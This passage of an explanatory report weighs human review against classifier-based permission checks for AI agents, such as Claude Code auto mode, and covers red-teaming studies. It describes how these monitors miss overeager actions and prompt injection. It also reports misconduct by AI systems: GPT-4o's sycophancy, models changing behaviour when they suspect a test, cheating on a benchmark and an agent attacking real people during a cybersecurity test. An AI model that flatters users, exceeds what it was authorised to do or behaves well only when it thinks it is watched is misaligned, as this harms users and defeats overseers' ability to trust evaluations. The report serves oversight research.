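### When a weak layer becomes a harmful one

Despite these weaknesses, human review can still reduce errors. Suppose the contracts agent makes 1,000 wrong edits and an automatic check stops 800. The company expects an employee to catch 90% of the remaining 200, leaving 20. If the employee catches only 20%, 160 get through. That is eight times as many as the company expected, but 40 fewer than without the employee.

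Review becomes harmful if the company relies on it to relax another safeguard. Imagine that managers find the automatic check annoying and loosen it, so that it stops only 500 wrong edits. They expect the employee to catch 450 of the other 500. The employee catches 100, and 400 reach customers, twice as many as the strict check would have let through on its own. To make up for the looser check, the employee would need this catch rate:

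break-even catch rate = 1 − (miss rate of strict check ÷ miss rate of loosened check) = 1 − (0.2 ÷ 0.5) = 60%

This assumes that the employee catches the same share of errors no matter how many arrive. The real share may well be lower when there are more edits to read.

Elish's account of a fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 shows how much can depend on a human when another safeguard is off. Uber's self-driving software failed to recognise a pedestrian. The car, a modified Volvo, had its own safety features that would probably have stopped it in time, but Uber disabled them whenever its software was driving. The last safeguard was a safety driver, who was looking down. Elish does not say that Uber disabled the features because a driver was present.

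A reviewer can also do direct harm by overriding a safeguard that works, as the operators at Three Mile Island did when they turned off the pumps. Some failures leave no time for review. Bainbridge argues that a failure that unfolds within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and that engineers should not build the plant if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable.

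## Two proposed repairs: redesigning the reviewer's task and letting software review first

Most of the critics' evidence concerns people doing a badly designed job, with too many requests, too little information and too little practice. Some researchers want to redesign the job so that a person can judge the important cases independently. Developers of coding agents have instead given the routine checking to a second model, which leaves people with only a few decisions. Both groups accept that nobody can read everything an agent does, but they disagree about whether a person or a model should judge first.

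### Designing the reviewer's job

Gaube and colleagues developed their framework from a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science research. They separate the task an AI system performs from the task of overseeing it, and describe each under the same headings: goals and risks, technology, people and organisation. In their hospital example, an AI tool marks possible bleeding on head scans and radiologists use the marks to make a diagnosis. In the separate oversight task, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses and a clinical safety officer watches for a decline in the tool's accuracy. The hospital has to give them both time to do this.

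Overseers work in a loop. They monitor the system, assess the risk, decide whether to act, intervene, and then look at what the intervention changed. For this to work, the answer to each of these questions has to be yes:

- Does the reviewer have the relevant information in time?
- Can the reviewer notice it among everything else on the screen?
- Can the reviewer interpret it correctly?
- Does the reviewer have the authority, skill and willingness to act?
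- Is there an intervention that would still work?

The questions are useful because each failure needs a different remedy. An employee whose approval window shows only a file name needs a better window rather than more training. A clerk who has no right to block the edit needs that right before a better window can help.

Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down who did what revealed that two people shared the oversight role and that each might leave the work to the other. Gaube and colleagues did not measure whether closing this gap helped reviewers catch more errors.

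### Conditions that a company can check

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) goes further by attaching an indicator to each condition for effective review. The article is about security software, where models now write code, defend it and search it for flaws, but the conditions apply equally well to contracts. Some indicators use seeded flaws, known errors that a company plants among real cases to see whether reviewers catch them.

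| Condition | What it requires | Indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | The reviewer can do the task unaided and regularly practises doing so | Share of seeded flaws caught without the machine's help |
| Time | The reviewer has longer than a competent person needs | Typical review time compared with the time allowed; length of the queue |
| Information | The reviewer has the evidence, its origin, the machine's uncertainty and the limits on what it may do | Gaps in a sample of decision records |
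| Judgement before verdict | The reviewer records an answer before seeing the machine's | Share of decisions with such a record; how often the two answers differ |
| Vigilance | The reviewer meets seeded flaws and varying reliability, so checking stays worthwhile | Seeded flaws caught over time; overrides compared with the machine's known error rate |

Ghanem also wants reviewers who are independent of the team that builds or runs the model, and a stop mechanism that staff have tested in drills.

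The override rate is the easiest of these indicators to collect. If the contracts agent gets 5% of its edits wrong and the employee rejects 1% of them, the employee is catching at most a fifth of the errors. The company can make this calculation only if it knows the agent's error rate from a source other than the approval log.

This repair differs from the other most clearly in requiring reviewers to form their own judgement before they see the agent's work. The employee would read the customer's terms, work out next year's price and write it down before seeing the agent's edit, so that the edit could not sway the calculation. Ghanem cites experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which people relied less on a machine's wrong answers when they had to commit to their own answer first. Ghanem still treats the benefit for reviewers of AI-written work as a hypothesis, which would be wrong if the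 order made no measurable difference.

An employee who prices every contract before looking at the agent's version has done most of the agent's work. Ghanem therefore reserves individual approval for actions that could cause serious harm or are irreversible, and only where there is time for an informed decision. For other actions, a named person sets an "action envelope", a set of limits within which the system may act alone, and people audit a sample afterwards. Ghanem predicts that at high volume such an audit will catch more errors than approving every action, but has not tested this.

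Reviewers also need a reason to look closely. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats skimming as a choice that weighs effort against benefit, which makes shallow review rational when a missed defect seems unlikely to matter, even for someone who means to be careful. It describes research in which people engaged more with an AI's output when checking took less effort or the consequences of an error were more obvious. A window that shows the old price, the new price and the clause that justifies the change may therefore help more than telling reviewers to concentrate.

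There is still little evidence for designed review. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies on putting principles such as accountability into practice in working machine learning systems. Many proposed an architecture or built a prototype, but fewer evaluated one in realistic use. Ghanem's article reports no new experiment.

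### Letting a model check first

The best-documented version of the second repair is auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, dates its launch to 24 March 2026. Until then, users who did not want to approve each command could isolate the agent in a sandbox, which took effort to set up, or turn the permission prompts off. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users who kept the prompts approved 93% of them. Auto mode replaces most of those prompts with a sequence of automatic checks:

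1. **Allowed actions.** The agent may read and search files without a check, and may do anything that a sufficiently narrow rule set by the user permits. It may also edit files inside the project folder, where the user can review the changes later.
2. **Fast filter.** Other actions, such as running shell commands or contacting outside services, go to a separate model called the classifier. It gives a one-word verdict, and Anthropic instructs it to block when in doubt.
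3. **Reasoned check.** If the filter blocks an action, the classifier processes the same material again, this time reasoning step by step before it gives a final verdict.
4. **Retry or return to the user.** The agent receives the reason for a block and tries to find a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, it has to stop and ask the user.

Most blocked actions therefore go back to the agent, and a person hears about them only if the blocks pile up.

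The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files the agent has opened. This keeps the agent from persuading the classifier to approve a command. It also protects the classifier from prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a file or web page that the agent will read. A separate program scans incoming material for such instructions and warns the agent about them.

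Withholding this material can leave the classifier without evidence it needs. Anthropic gives the example of a user who says "cancel my job", after which the agent searches a shared computing cluster and tries to delete the job with the most similar name. The classifier cannot see the search results, so it cannot tell whether the job belongs to the user, and it should block the deletion. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), a comparison of three such checkers, notes that the one in OpenAI's Codex, by contrast, also reads shortened tool outputs and can run its own read-only queries. This gives it more evidence but also gives an attacker more ways to reach it.

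Codex otherwise follows a similar plan. OpenAI calls its Auto-review "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". A second agent answers the requests that would have gone to the user, while the limits on the first agent stay the same. OpenAI reports that its internal sessions using Auto-review stop for human approval about 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval. It also reports that Codex finds an acceptable alternative after a refusal in more than half of cases. Repeated refusals end the attempt.

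Escalation to a person has become weaker in one respect. At launch, Claude Code ended an unattended run when it reached the limit on blocked actions, since there was no user to ask. Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, says that the blocked action does not run but the agent continues working. An unattended agent can now keep attempting actions that the classifier blocks without anyone being told.

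### What the March 2026 figures imply

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real "overeager" actions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. In the overeager actions, the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised.

| | False alarms on real actions | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
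| Filter and reasoned check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoned check reduces the number of good actions the classifier blocks from about 850 in every 10,000 to 40, which makes auto mode bearable to use. It also makes auto mode less safe, because the share of overeager actions that get through rises from about one in 15 to one in six.

Even a 0.4% false alarm rate can mean that most blocks are mistakes, because dangerous actions are rare. Suppose one action in 1,000 is overeager. Out of 10,000 actions, the classifier would block about eight of the ten overeager ones, along with 40 harmless ones. A user reviewing the blocks would find five false alarms for every real catch, and might soon stop reviewing them.

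The chance of a miss also grows with each overeager action an agent attempts. If the classifier misses 17% of these actions and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is 1 − 0.83¹⁰, or about 84%. The 17% estimate is uncertain because it comes from nine misses in 52 cases, which is compatible with a true rate of roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic also collected the 52 cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the test leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed.

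In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, it treated "Clean up the PR", a request about a proposed code change, as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no version that did more good than harm.

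Ambiguous requests seem to make the problem much worse. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test of deliberately unclear tasks in which auto mode failed to block 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority, partly because some of those actions were edits to project files, which the classifier never checks.

Anthropic has since given the classifier more context. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the classifier's miss rate on artificial attacks devised by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, then fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers that August, citing among other evidence an experiment in which it stopped far more dangerous commands than 1,053 paid testers did.

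### When is it worth asking a person?

Both repairs need a rule for deciding which actions a person should review. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derive a simple one in *Act or Escalate?*. Let *p* be the chance that an action is wrong, *H* the harm if it is, and *c* the cost of a review. Letting the action through causes an average harm of *pH*, while asking a person who is always right costs *c*. The agent should therefore ask when *pH* exceeds *c*, or equivalently when its chance of being right is below 1 − *c*/*H*. For example, if the harm from an error is four times the cost of a review, the agent should act alone only when it is at least 75% likely to be right.

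Real reviewers miss things. If a reviewer catches a share *k* of the wrong actions, the average cost of asking is the review plus the harm that still gets through:

cost of asking = *c* + *p*(1 − *k*)*H*

Asking is cheaper than letting the action through when this is less than *pH*, which simplifies to:

ask a person when *k* × *p* × *H* > *c*

The left-hand side is the harm we can expect the review to prevent. The right-hand side should include the loss from any good actions the reviewer wrongly blocks, as well as the reviewer's time.

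Suppose the contracts agent is about to replace a signed contract. There is a 2% chance that the new version is wrong, a wrong version costs £1,000, and a review costs £5. Without a review, errors cost £20 on average. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors prevents £18 of that, so the agent should request a review. A reviewer who catches 20% prevents only £4, so the company would do better without one. The review breaks even when the reviewer catches 25% of errors (£5 ÷ £20).

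This does not mean that the company should let the edit through. It could also forbid the agent to replace signed contracts and have an employee make the change. If that costs £12 and the employee makes no mistakes, the options compare like this:

| Option | With a reviewer who catches 90% | With a reviewer who catches 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Let the edit through | £20 | £20 |
| Ask the reviewer | £7 | £21 |
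| Forbid the edit and do it by hand | £12 | £12 |

The company should ask when it has the good reviewer and take the permission away when it has the poor one. A company that assumes its reviewers are perfect will never notice this difference, because it will calculate the cost of asking as only £5.

The catch rate also depends on how often the agent asks for approval. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes for the first 25 requests, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to 20%. The simulation used 125 agent actions, many chosen because they were hard to classify. Sending the reviewer every action let through 57% of the dangerous ones, while sending only the riskiest 64% of actions let through 42%. The simulation did not measure real reviewers, so it shows only what would happen if people tire in roughly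 this way.

If the employee in the contracts example tired at this rate, their catch rate would fall below the break-even 25% at the 63rd request. But the company should stop asking before then, because each routine request uses up attention that a later, more dangerous one will need. An attacker could exploit this. In Turan's simulation, when a guard sent 88% of routine actions for approval, a malicious action hidden behind 50 harmless ones had a 40% chance of getting past the tired reviewer. With a guard that sent only 26%, the chance stayed at zero until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions.

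The case for review is stronger when errors can spread. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this situation, in which later actions build on earlier ones that nobody checked. If an agent copies a wrong discount into a template, every contract made from that template will be wrong. Some review can then be worthwhile even when the harm from a single action is less than the cost of reviewing it. In one example, that harm is about a third of the review cost, and the best policy is to review around a fifth of actions. The model assumes that reviewed actions do no harm, so the benefit of review would be smaller with a reviewer who misses errors.

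Somebody or something also has to estimate *p*. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on decisions such as whether to approve a loan, and found no common standard for when to ask. GPT-5-mini tended to act alone once it was about 53% likely to be right, and Llama 4 Maverick at about 92%. In two-thirds of the comparisons, the models overestimated their own accuracy. Training fixed the decision rule almost completely for one small model, but only when the prompt included the likely accuracy of its prediction. Without that figure, it made the right choice about 84% of the time. This is a good reason not to base the decision on the agent's own confidence, and Claude Code and Codex use separate classifiers instead.

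### Who should judge first?

Supporters of designed review can object that auto mode leaves the model to judge what the user meant to allow, the question it is worst placed to answer. Most of its misses concern that question, and the user is the authority on it. Ghanem argues more generally that a checker can compare an action with a stated requirement, but only the people the system serves can decide whether the requirement is right. Ghanem also warns that a checker built from the same family of models as the agent may share its blind spots, and Anthropic uses one Claude model to check another. If both models miss a problem, a person who is told only about blocked actions has no chance to catch it.

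Supporters of software review have an equally strong reply that hardly anyone will properly review each command themselves. If a session contains 200 commands and a proper review of each takes two minutes, the user needs almost seven hours to check them. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks switched off. For those users, the alternative to a classifier that misses one overeager action in six is no permission check. Ghanem's conditions would rule out most approvals that people now give, since the reviewers have neither the time nor an independent view.

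The two sides disagree less about what a person should review. Anthropic reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts by mid-2026 but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work. Some of those rejections will have been about taste rather than safety. Still, people seem more willing to exercise judgement over a whole plan than over the next command, and reviewing a plan also lets them say what they do and do not authorise.

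Anthropic does not recommend auto mode for everything. In March it described auto mode as "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and conceded that it is arguably a step backwards for someone who already checks every action carefully. In August, when it made auto mode the default, it again advised users to review high-stakes production changes. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories published by Anthropic, quotes Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, who switches out of auto mode when working on live infrastructure and verifies each action by hand. Kunsman in effect applies the escalation rule, weighing the time saved against what the agent could get wrong and "how catastrophic that would be". Engineers at two other companies keep a human check on messages and code reviews that go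 to colleagues.

Kunsman's method works when the user can tell beforehand that a session is dangerous. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches", a routine request to delete unused versions of some code, and the agent started deleting branches on the shared server. Users can guard against some of these surprises with a rule that requires a prompt before a particular command runs, even in auto mode. The contracts company could require one for the command that replaces a signed file. But such rules match the command as written, so an agent that overwrote the file another way might not trigger the prompt.

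## How much can human review find before release?

A company can't require approval before its agent replaces a signed contract unless somebody has thought of that danger. Such safeguards therefore depend heavily on what people find before launch and whether anyone acts on it.

### How people look for failures

In open-ended red teaming, testers get few instructions and try whatever occurs to them. This is a good way to find failures that nobody has listed, but it reveals little about how often those failures would happen in ordinary use.

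Expert probing relies on people who know a subject or a model well. A chemist can tell whether a model's instructions for making a poison would work, and a contract lawyer can tell whether a reworded discount clause changes what the customer owes, while most other testers would have to guess.

A structured test set is a fixed collection of inputs with a rule for scoring the outputs. Because the inputs stay the same, developers can compare two versions of a model and see if one is worse, provided someone thought to include the relevant cases.

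Reviewers can also read a random sample of ordinary outputs, which gives a fair estimate of how often users will meet a common fault but will seldom include a rare one. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a comparison of British and EU documents on testing AI in public services, notes that a UK testing framework's illustrative pass mark is more than 80% of sampled outputs judged acceptable. A system that only just passed could produce almost 200,000 unacceptable outputs in a million. That rate might be acceptable for first drafts that an official will rewrite, but not for contract prices. British audit offices also recommend running the same prompt several times, which helps because a model can get a question right once and wrong the next time.

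Finally, someone has to weigh the results and decide whether to launch. This step rarely uncovers new faults, but it can keep known ones from reaching users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one such decision. Anthropic combined its own tests with outside testing by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm due to misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents during cybersecurity tests, and released the model.

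### What 324 red teamers found in 2022

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes an early large study of human red teaming at Anthropic. The researchers recruited 324 crowdworkers, who held open-ended conversations with an AI assistant and tried to get it to say harmful things. After each message, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. This gave the worker two chances to find a failure and gave the researchers training data. At the end of each conversation, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.

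The workers did not know which model they were attacking. The models came in three sizes and four types:

- a plain language model
- the same model with a prompt containing 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation
- a filtered version, which wrote 16 replies and showed only the two that a scoring model ranked least harmful
- a model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback

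The workers made 38,961 attacks and rated about 35% of them successful. Models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger, while the other types showed no clear trend. The filtered models were the hardest to attack, though often because they gave evasive answers.

The result for the prompted model suggests that structured test sets can overstate how well a safeguard works. In Anthropic's earlier work, the prompt had made models much less toxic on a fixed set of inputs. Against live attackers, it made no clear difference. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that the fixed inputs were less hostile than attacks from people who could adapt their approach during a conversation.

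The human search had large gaps too. About 50 workers produced some 80% of the attacks. Anthropic paid by the set of conversations, so some of them saved time by using a template, asking for an insulting term for one group after another. The data therefore contain far fewer than 38,961 separate ideas. Nobody tried to get the models to write malicious code, although their training data included code. Anthropic's staff found in informal tests that the model trained on human feedback would play a malevolent character when asked, a type of attack that was missing from the data.

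People also disagreed about what counted as a failure, so a red team's count of failures depends on who judges the attacks. When three reviewers re-rated a sample of 1,000 attacks, their agreement with one another and with the original attacker was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. It rose to 0.49 when Ganguli and colleagues reduced the scale to success or failure. Some workers had asked for instructions for making bombs or drugs and may not have known whether the answers were any good.

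### Searching and repairing in rounds

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to make one type of failure extremely rare by finding examples of it and training on them, a method called adversarial training. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) used a simple task in which one model continued a story by a sentence and a classifier had to block any sentence that introduced an injury to a character. Contractors wrote injurious passages that the classifier failed to block, and the researchers added these to its training data. In later rounds, the researchers added automatic paraphrases of the passages, and then gave the contractors a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier and suggested replacements.

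The researchers measured how long a contractor needed, on average, to find a new failure:

| | Original classifier | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to beat the classifier, but the tool offset most of that gain. Contractors with the tool took only six minutes longer to beat the improved classifier than unaided contractors had taken to beat the original. Time to failure therefore depends on the attackers as well as the system. When the researchers attacked the classifier themselves, using the same tool but different tactics, they found more blatant failures than the contractors had.

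The researchers learned almost nothing about the improvement from random sampling. They collected 100,033 new passages and had people label each one at least twice, which produced more than 200,000 judgements. Only 2,447 passages contained an injury. The original and final classifiers each missed two of those, and an intermediate version missed three, even though the classifiers differed clearly under attack. The results from the random sample and from the attacks are not strictly comparable, because the researchers used a stricter setting of the classifier for the random sample, which also blocked about a quarter of the harmless passages.

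### Can models do the searching instead?

Ganguli and colleagues left a comparison of human and automated red teaming to later work. Ziegler and colleagues tried without success to train a language model to find failures in their classifier, so they relied on people assisted by software. Models are much better now, and testers use them to search for failures on a scale that people cannot match.

Skilled human attackers still find ways through models' safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. According to the government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published in December 2025, AISI's red teamers once needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. For a later generation of models, they needed several hours, about 40 times as long, but every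 system they tested remained vulnerable to some kind of bypass. This result resembles Redwood's, in that repairs made failures slower to find but did not remove them.

Automated review can cover many transcripts and still miss an incident, as a case at Anthropic shows. In the summer of 2026, the company wanted to know whether its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to have no internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an AI agent helped search about 141,000 transcripts and that the company identified three incidents. The search had missed another set of transcripts from tests with internet access, which Anthropic found in August while preparing files to share with METR. That set contained a fourth incident, from January.

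Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. A person reading one flagged transcript a minute would have needed about 85 working years. But the original mistake was in choosing where to look, so reading the selected transcripts more carefully would not have corrected it.

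People can also help measure what automated review misses. When AISI built a monitor to detect models cheating in tests, it estimated the monitor's miss rate by comparing its verdicts with examples of cheating that people had identified by hand. AISI still presented its results as lower bounds. The estimated miss rate may be too low, because the examples leave out any form of cheating that people overlooked.

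None of these results shows whether people or models find more failures. Finding out would take a trial in which both attack the same system with the same budget. The trial should count the distinct serious failures each side finds and how many both find, because a weaker searcher may still be worth using if it finds different failures. Until such a trial is run, the evidence favours having models do most of the searching while people decide where to search and what counts as a failure.

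### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A company can also overrule a warning from its reviewers, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the case in unusual detail. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

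OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on its own. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The update then went through review, where automated tests of its abilities and behaviour generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. People seemed to like it, though user approval had also shaped the training. Experienced staff tried the model by hand, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and the hands-on testing did not explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although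 staff had discussed the risk and the company's published rules for its models discouraged it.

OpenAI had to choose between the good scores and the unease of its testers. It launched, and later called this "the wrong call".

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | After two days of monitoring, the problem is clear; late that night OpenAI changes the model's standing instructions to reduce it |
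| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts a full rollback, which takes about 24 hours |

The automated tests and the A/B test missed the fault because neither measured sycophancy. OpenAI said it would add a sycophancy test to its launch process. Testers did notice something wrong, but the company did not act on it. More testing of the same kind would not have fixed this second failure, since the decision-makers could have favoured good scores again. OpenAI therefore changed its rules so that behavioural problems can block a launch even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the measurements look good.

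Nathan Lambert, who writes about how developers train language models, partly sympathises with the original decision. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check, and argues that engineers naturally trust what they can measure over a gut feeling. Lambert also notes that models often seem odd in ways that are hard to pin down. If testers feel uneasy about most new versions, their unease is weak evidence of a problem in any particular one.

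OpenAI's account doesn't include how often the testers' vague warnings had come before real trouble. If two of their last ten had, a short delay to investigate would have been easy to justify, whereas launching would look more reasonable if the rate had been one in 200. The company could also have asked the uneasy testers for the conversations that bothered them and looked for a pattern, rather than choosing only between launching and withholding the update. OpenAI has since proposed something similar, an optional "alpha" phase in which interested users try a model and comment directly before launch.

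### What a clean test can prove

Even a perfect reviewer who acts on every warning can only rule out so much. Suppose a system fails in a proportion *p* of uses, and testers run *n* independent tests that represent real use. The chance that every test passes is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

To find a 95% upper bound, look for the failure rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

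Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If the true failure rate were higher than this, the tests would have revealed at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

After 10,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%. For a system with a million uses a day, that is up to 300 failures daily, though the true number might be zero. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, testers would need three million clean results, which would take someone checking one a minute about 28 working years. The contracts agent's limit of one wrong price in 10,000 edits is easier to verify, but even that takes 30,000 edits without an error.

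These figures assume that reviewers recognise every failure they see. If they catch only a share *k* of them, the bound becomes 3/(*k* × *n*). If reviewers miss half the failures, the bound doubles, and the 10,000 clean tests are compatible with up to 600 failures a day.

Repetition weakens the result further. The 10,000 tests might consist of 100 templates with 100 small variations on each, much like the crowdworkers' lists of insults. If all the variations on a template tend to pass or fail together, the testers have learned little more than they would from 100 independent tests. The bound is then close to 3%, or 30,000 failures a day.

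The formula does not apply to red teaming, because attackers choose unusual inputs. If 10,000 red-team attempts cause no failures, that does not show that the failure rate in ordinary use is below 0.03%. The rate may be much lower, since most users are not trying to break anything, or it may be higher, since the attackers may have overlooked something that users do every day. Red teaming is better than random sampling at showing that a failure exists, but worse at estimating how common it is. When failures are too rare to count, developers can use Redwood's measure, which is how much effort a skilled attacker needs to find one.

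### When a model suspects that it is in a test

The calculation also assumes that a model behaves the same in tests as in real use, which is doubtful if the model can tell the two apart. Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to be better at hiding that they have recognised a test.

AISI has found that recent models very often consider whether they are being evaluated. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, warns that several of the properties people rely on to oversee AI systems are weakening.

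In the worst case, a model always behaves well when it considers that it might be in a test, and never considers this in real use. If it considers this in 96% of 10,000 tests, only the other 400 provide evidence of how it will behave after release. The upper bound on the failure rate then rises from 3/10,000 to 3/400, or 0.75%, which means up to 7,500 failures in a million uses instead of 300. Real models are unlikely to be this extreme, because a model can consider whether it is being tested without concluding that it is, and even a model that concludes this may not change its behaviour.

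The effect of test awareness on behaviour is harder to measure. Anthropic examined its models' internal activity during audits and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company says little about whether those choices were better or worse than the ones the model would otherwise have made, or by how much.

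In one small experiment, a model cheated much less when its prompt said it was being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs in an environment built to tempt it to cheat, but in only 7% after peralice added one line to the prompt stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work tentative, and these figures come from a single, rather obvious trap. But a developer who saw only the 7% would underestimate the cheating without the added line by a factor of about five.

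OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared safety tests with similar situations in real use, where an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed the results considerably, and a false account of the purpose moved them in the opposite direction from a true one. The gaps were largest in the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. For instance, a contracts agent that thought testers were measuring its persistence might ignore a warning that it would respect in real use.

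Bad behaviour in a test still matters when the model thought nothing was real. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators count such behaviour as important evidence of a fault, whatever the model believes about its surroundings.

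A model's awareness that it is being tested can therefore make one model look better than it is and another look worse. Testers cannot apply the same correction to every model, and have to compare each model's behavior in tests with its behavior in real use.

### Checking forecasts against use

Hsu and Arnesen report that OpenAI has begun to track this gap directly. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) also lists simulated deployment among the company's methods, alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits. To learn how much pre-release review finds, a developer would also have to record, before launch, how often it expects each failure mode to occur. It could then measure the same failures in use.

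For the contracts agent, testers might forecast one wrong price in 10,000 edits. After launch, staff would check a random sample of 30,000 edits against the customers' terms. They should find about three errors. If they find 12, that is very unlikely to be chance, and the forecast was too low. The sample has to be random because customers who pay too little seldom complain, so relying on complaints would distort the count. A company that starts with a small group of users can make this comparison before the agent reaches everyone else.

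The company also needs to plan the measurement before launch. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that information about failures, operating conditions and exposure (how much people used the system, and for what) may be impossible to recover if nobody collected it from the start. Twelve wrong prices would be a much worse result if the agent made 1,000 edits than if it made a million.

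A second comparison would cover the failures that nobody forecast. If testers record 45 serious failure modes before launch and another 15 appear in the first six months of use, the review found at most 75% of the total, since others may not have appeared yet. Sycophancy in GPT-4o would count as a miss, with a note that some testers had sensed a problem.

Neither comparison works for the worst failures, because nobody can wait for enough catastrophes to learn whether a rating of "low" was right. A developer can only check its forecasts of milder failures and, if those are badly wrong, trust its forecasts of severe ones less.

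## Do people catch errors while a system is in use?

Failures that testers miss reach users, who may see one bad action among hundreds of good ones. The share they catch varies widely between experiments. Paid testers in one study stopped fewer than one in seven dangerous commands. Swedish radiologists working with AI found four in five cancers in a screening programme where fewer than one woman in a hundred had cancer.

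### Why rare errors get through

*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research that found people get worse at spotting a signal as it becomes rarer and as they watch for longer. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no judgements, explains why rarity would cause problems even for a reviewer whose attention never slipped.

Suppose each of the contracts agent's edits gives the employee some impression of how wrong it looks. Wrong edits look worse on average, but the two groups overlap, because an unusual discount can look wrong and be correct. The employee blocks every edit that looks worse than some threshold. Their sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the average wrong edit and the average good one, measured in standard deviations (the usual measure of spread within each group). A company can calculate it from two rates:

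*d′* = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

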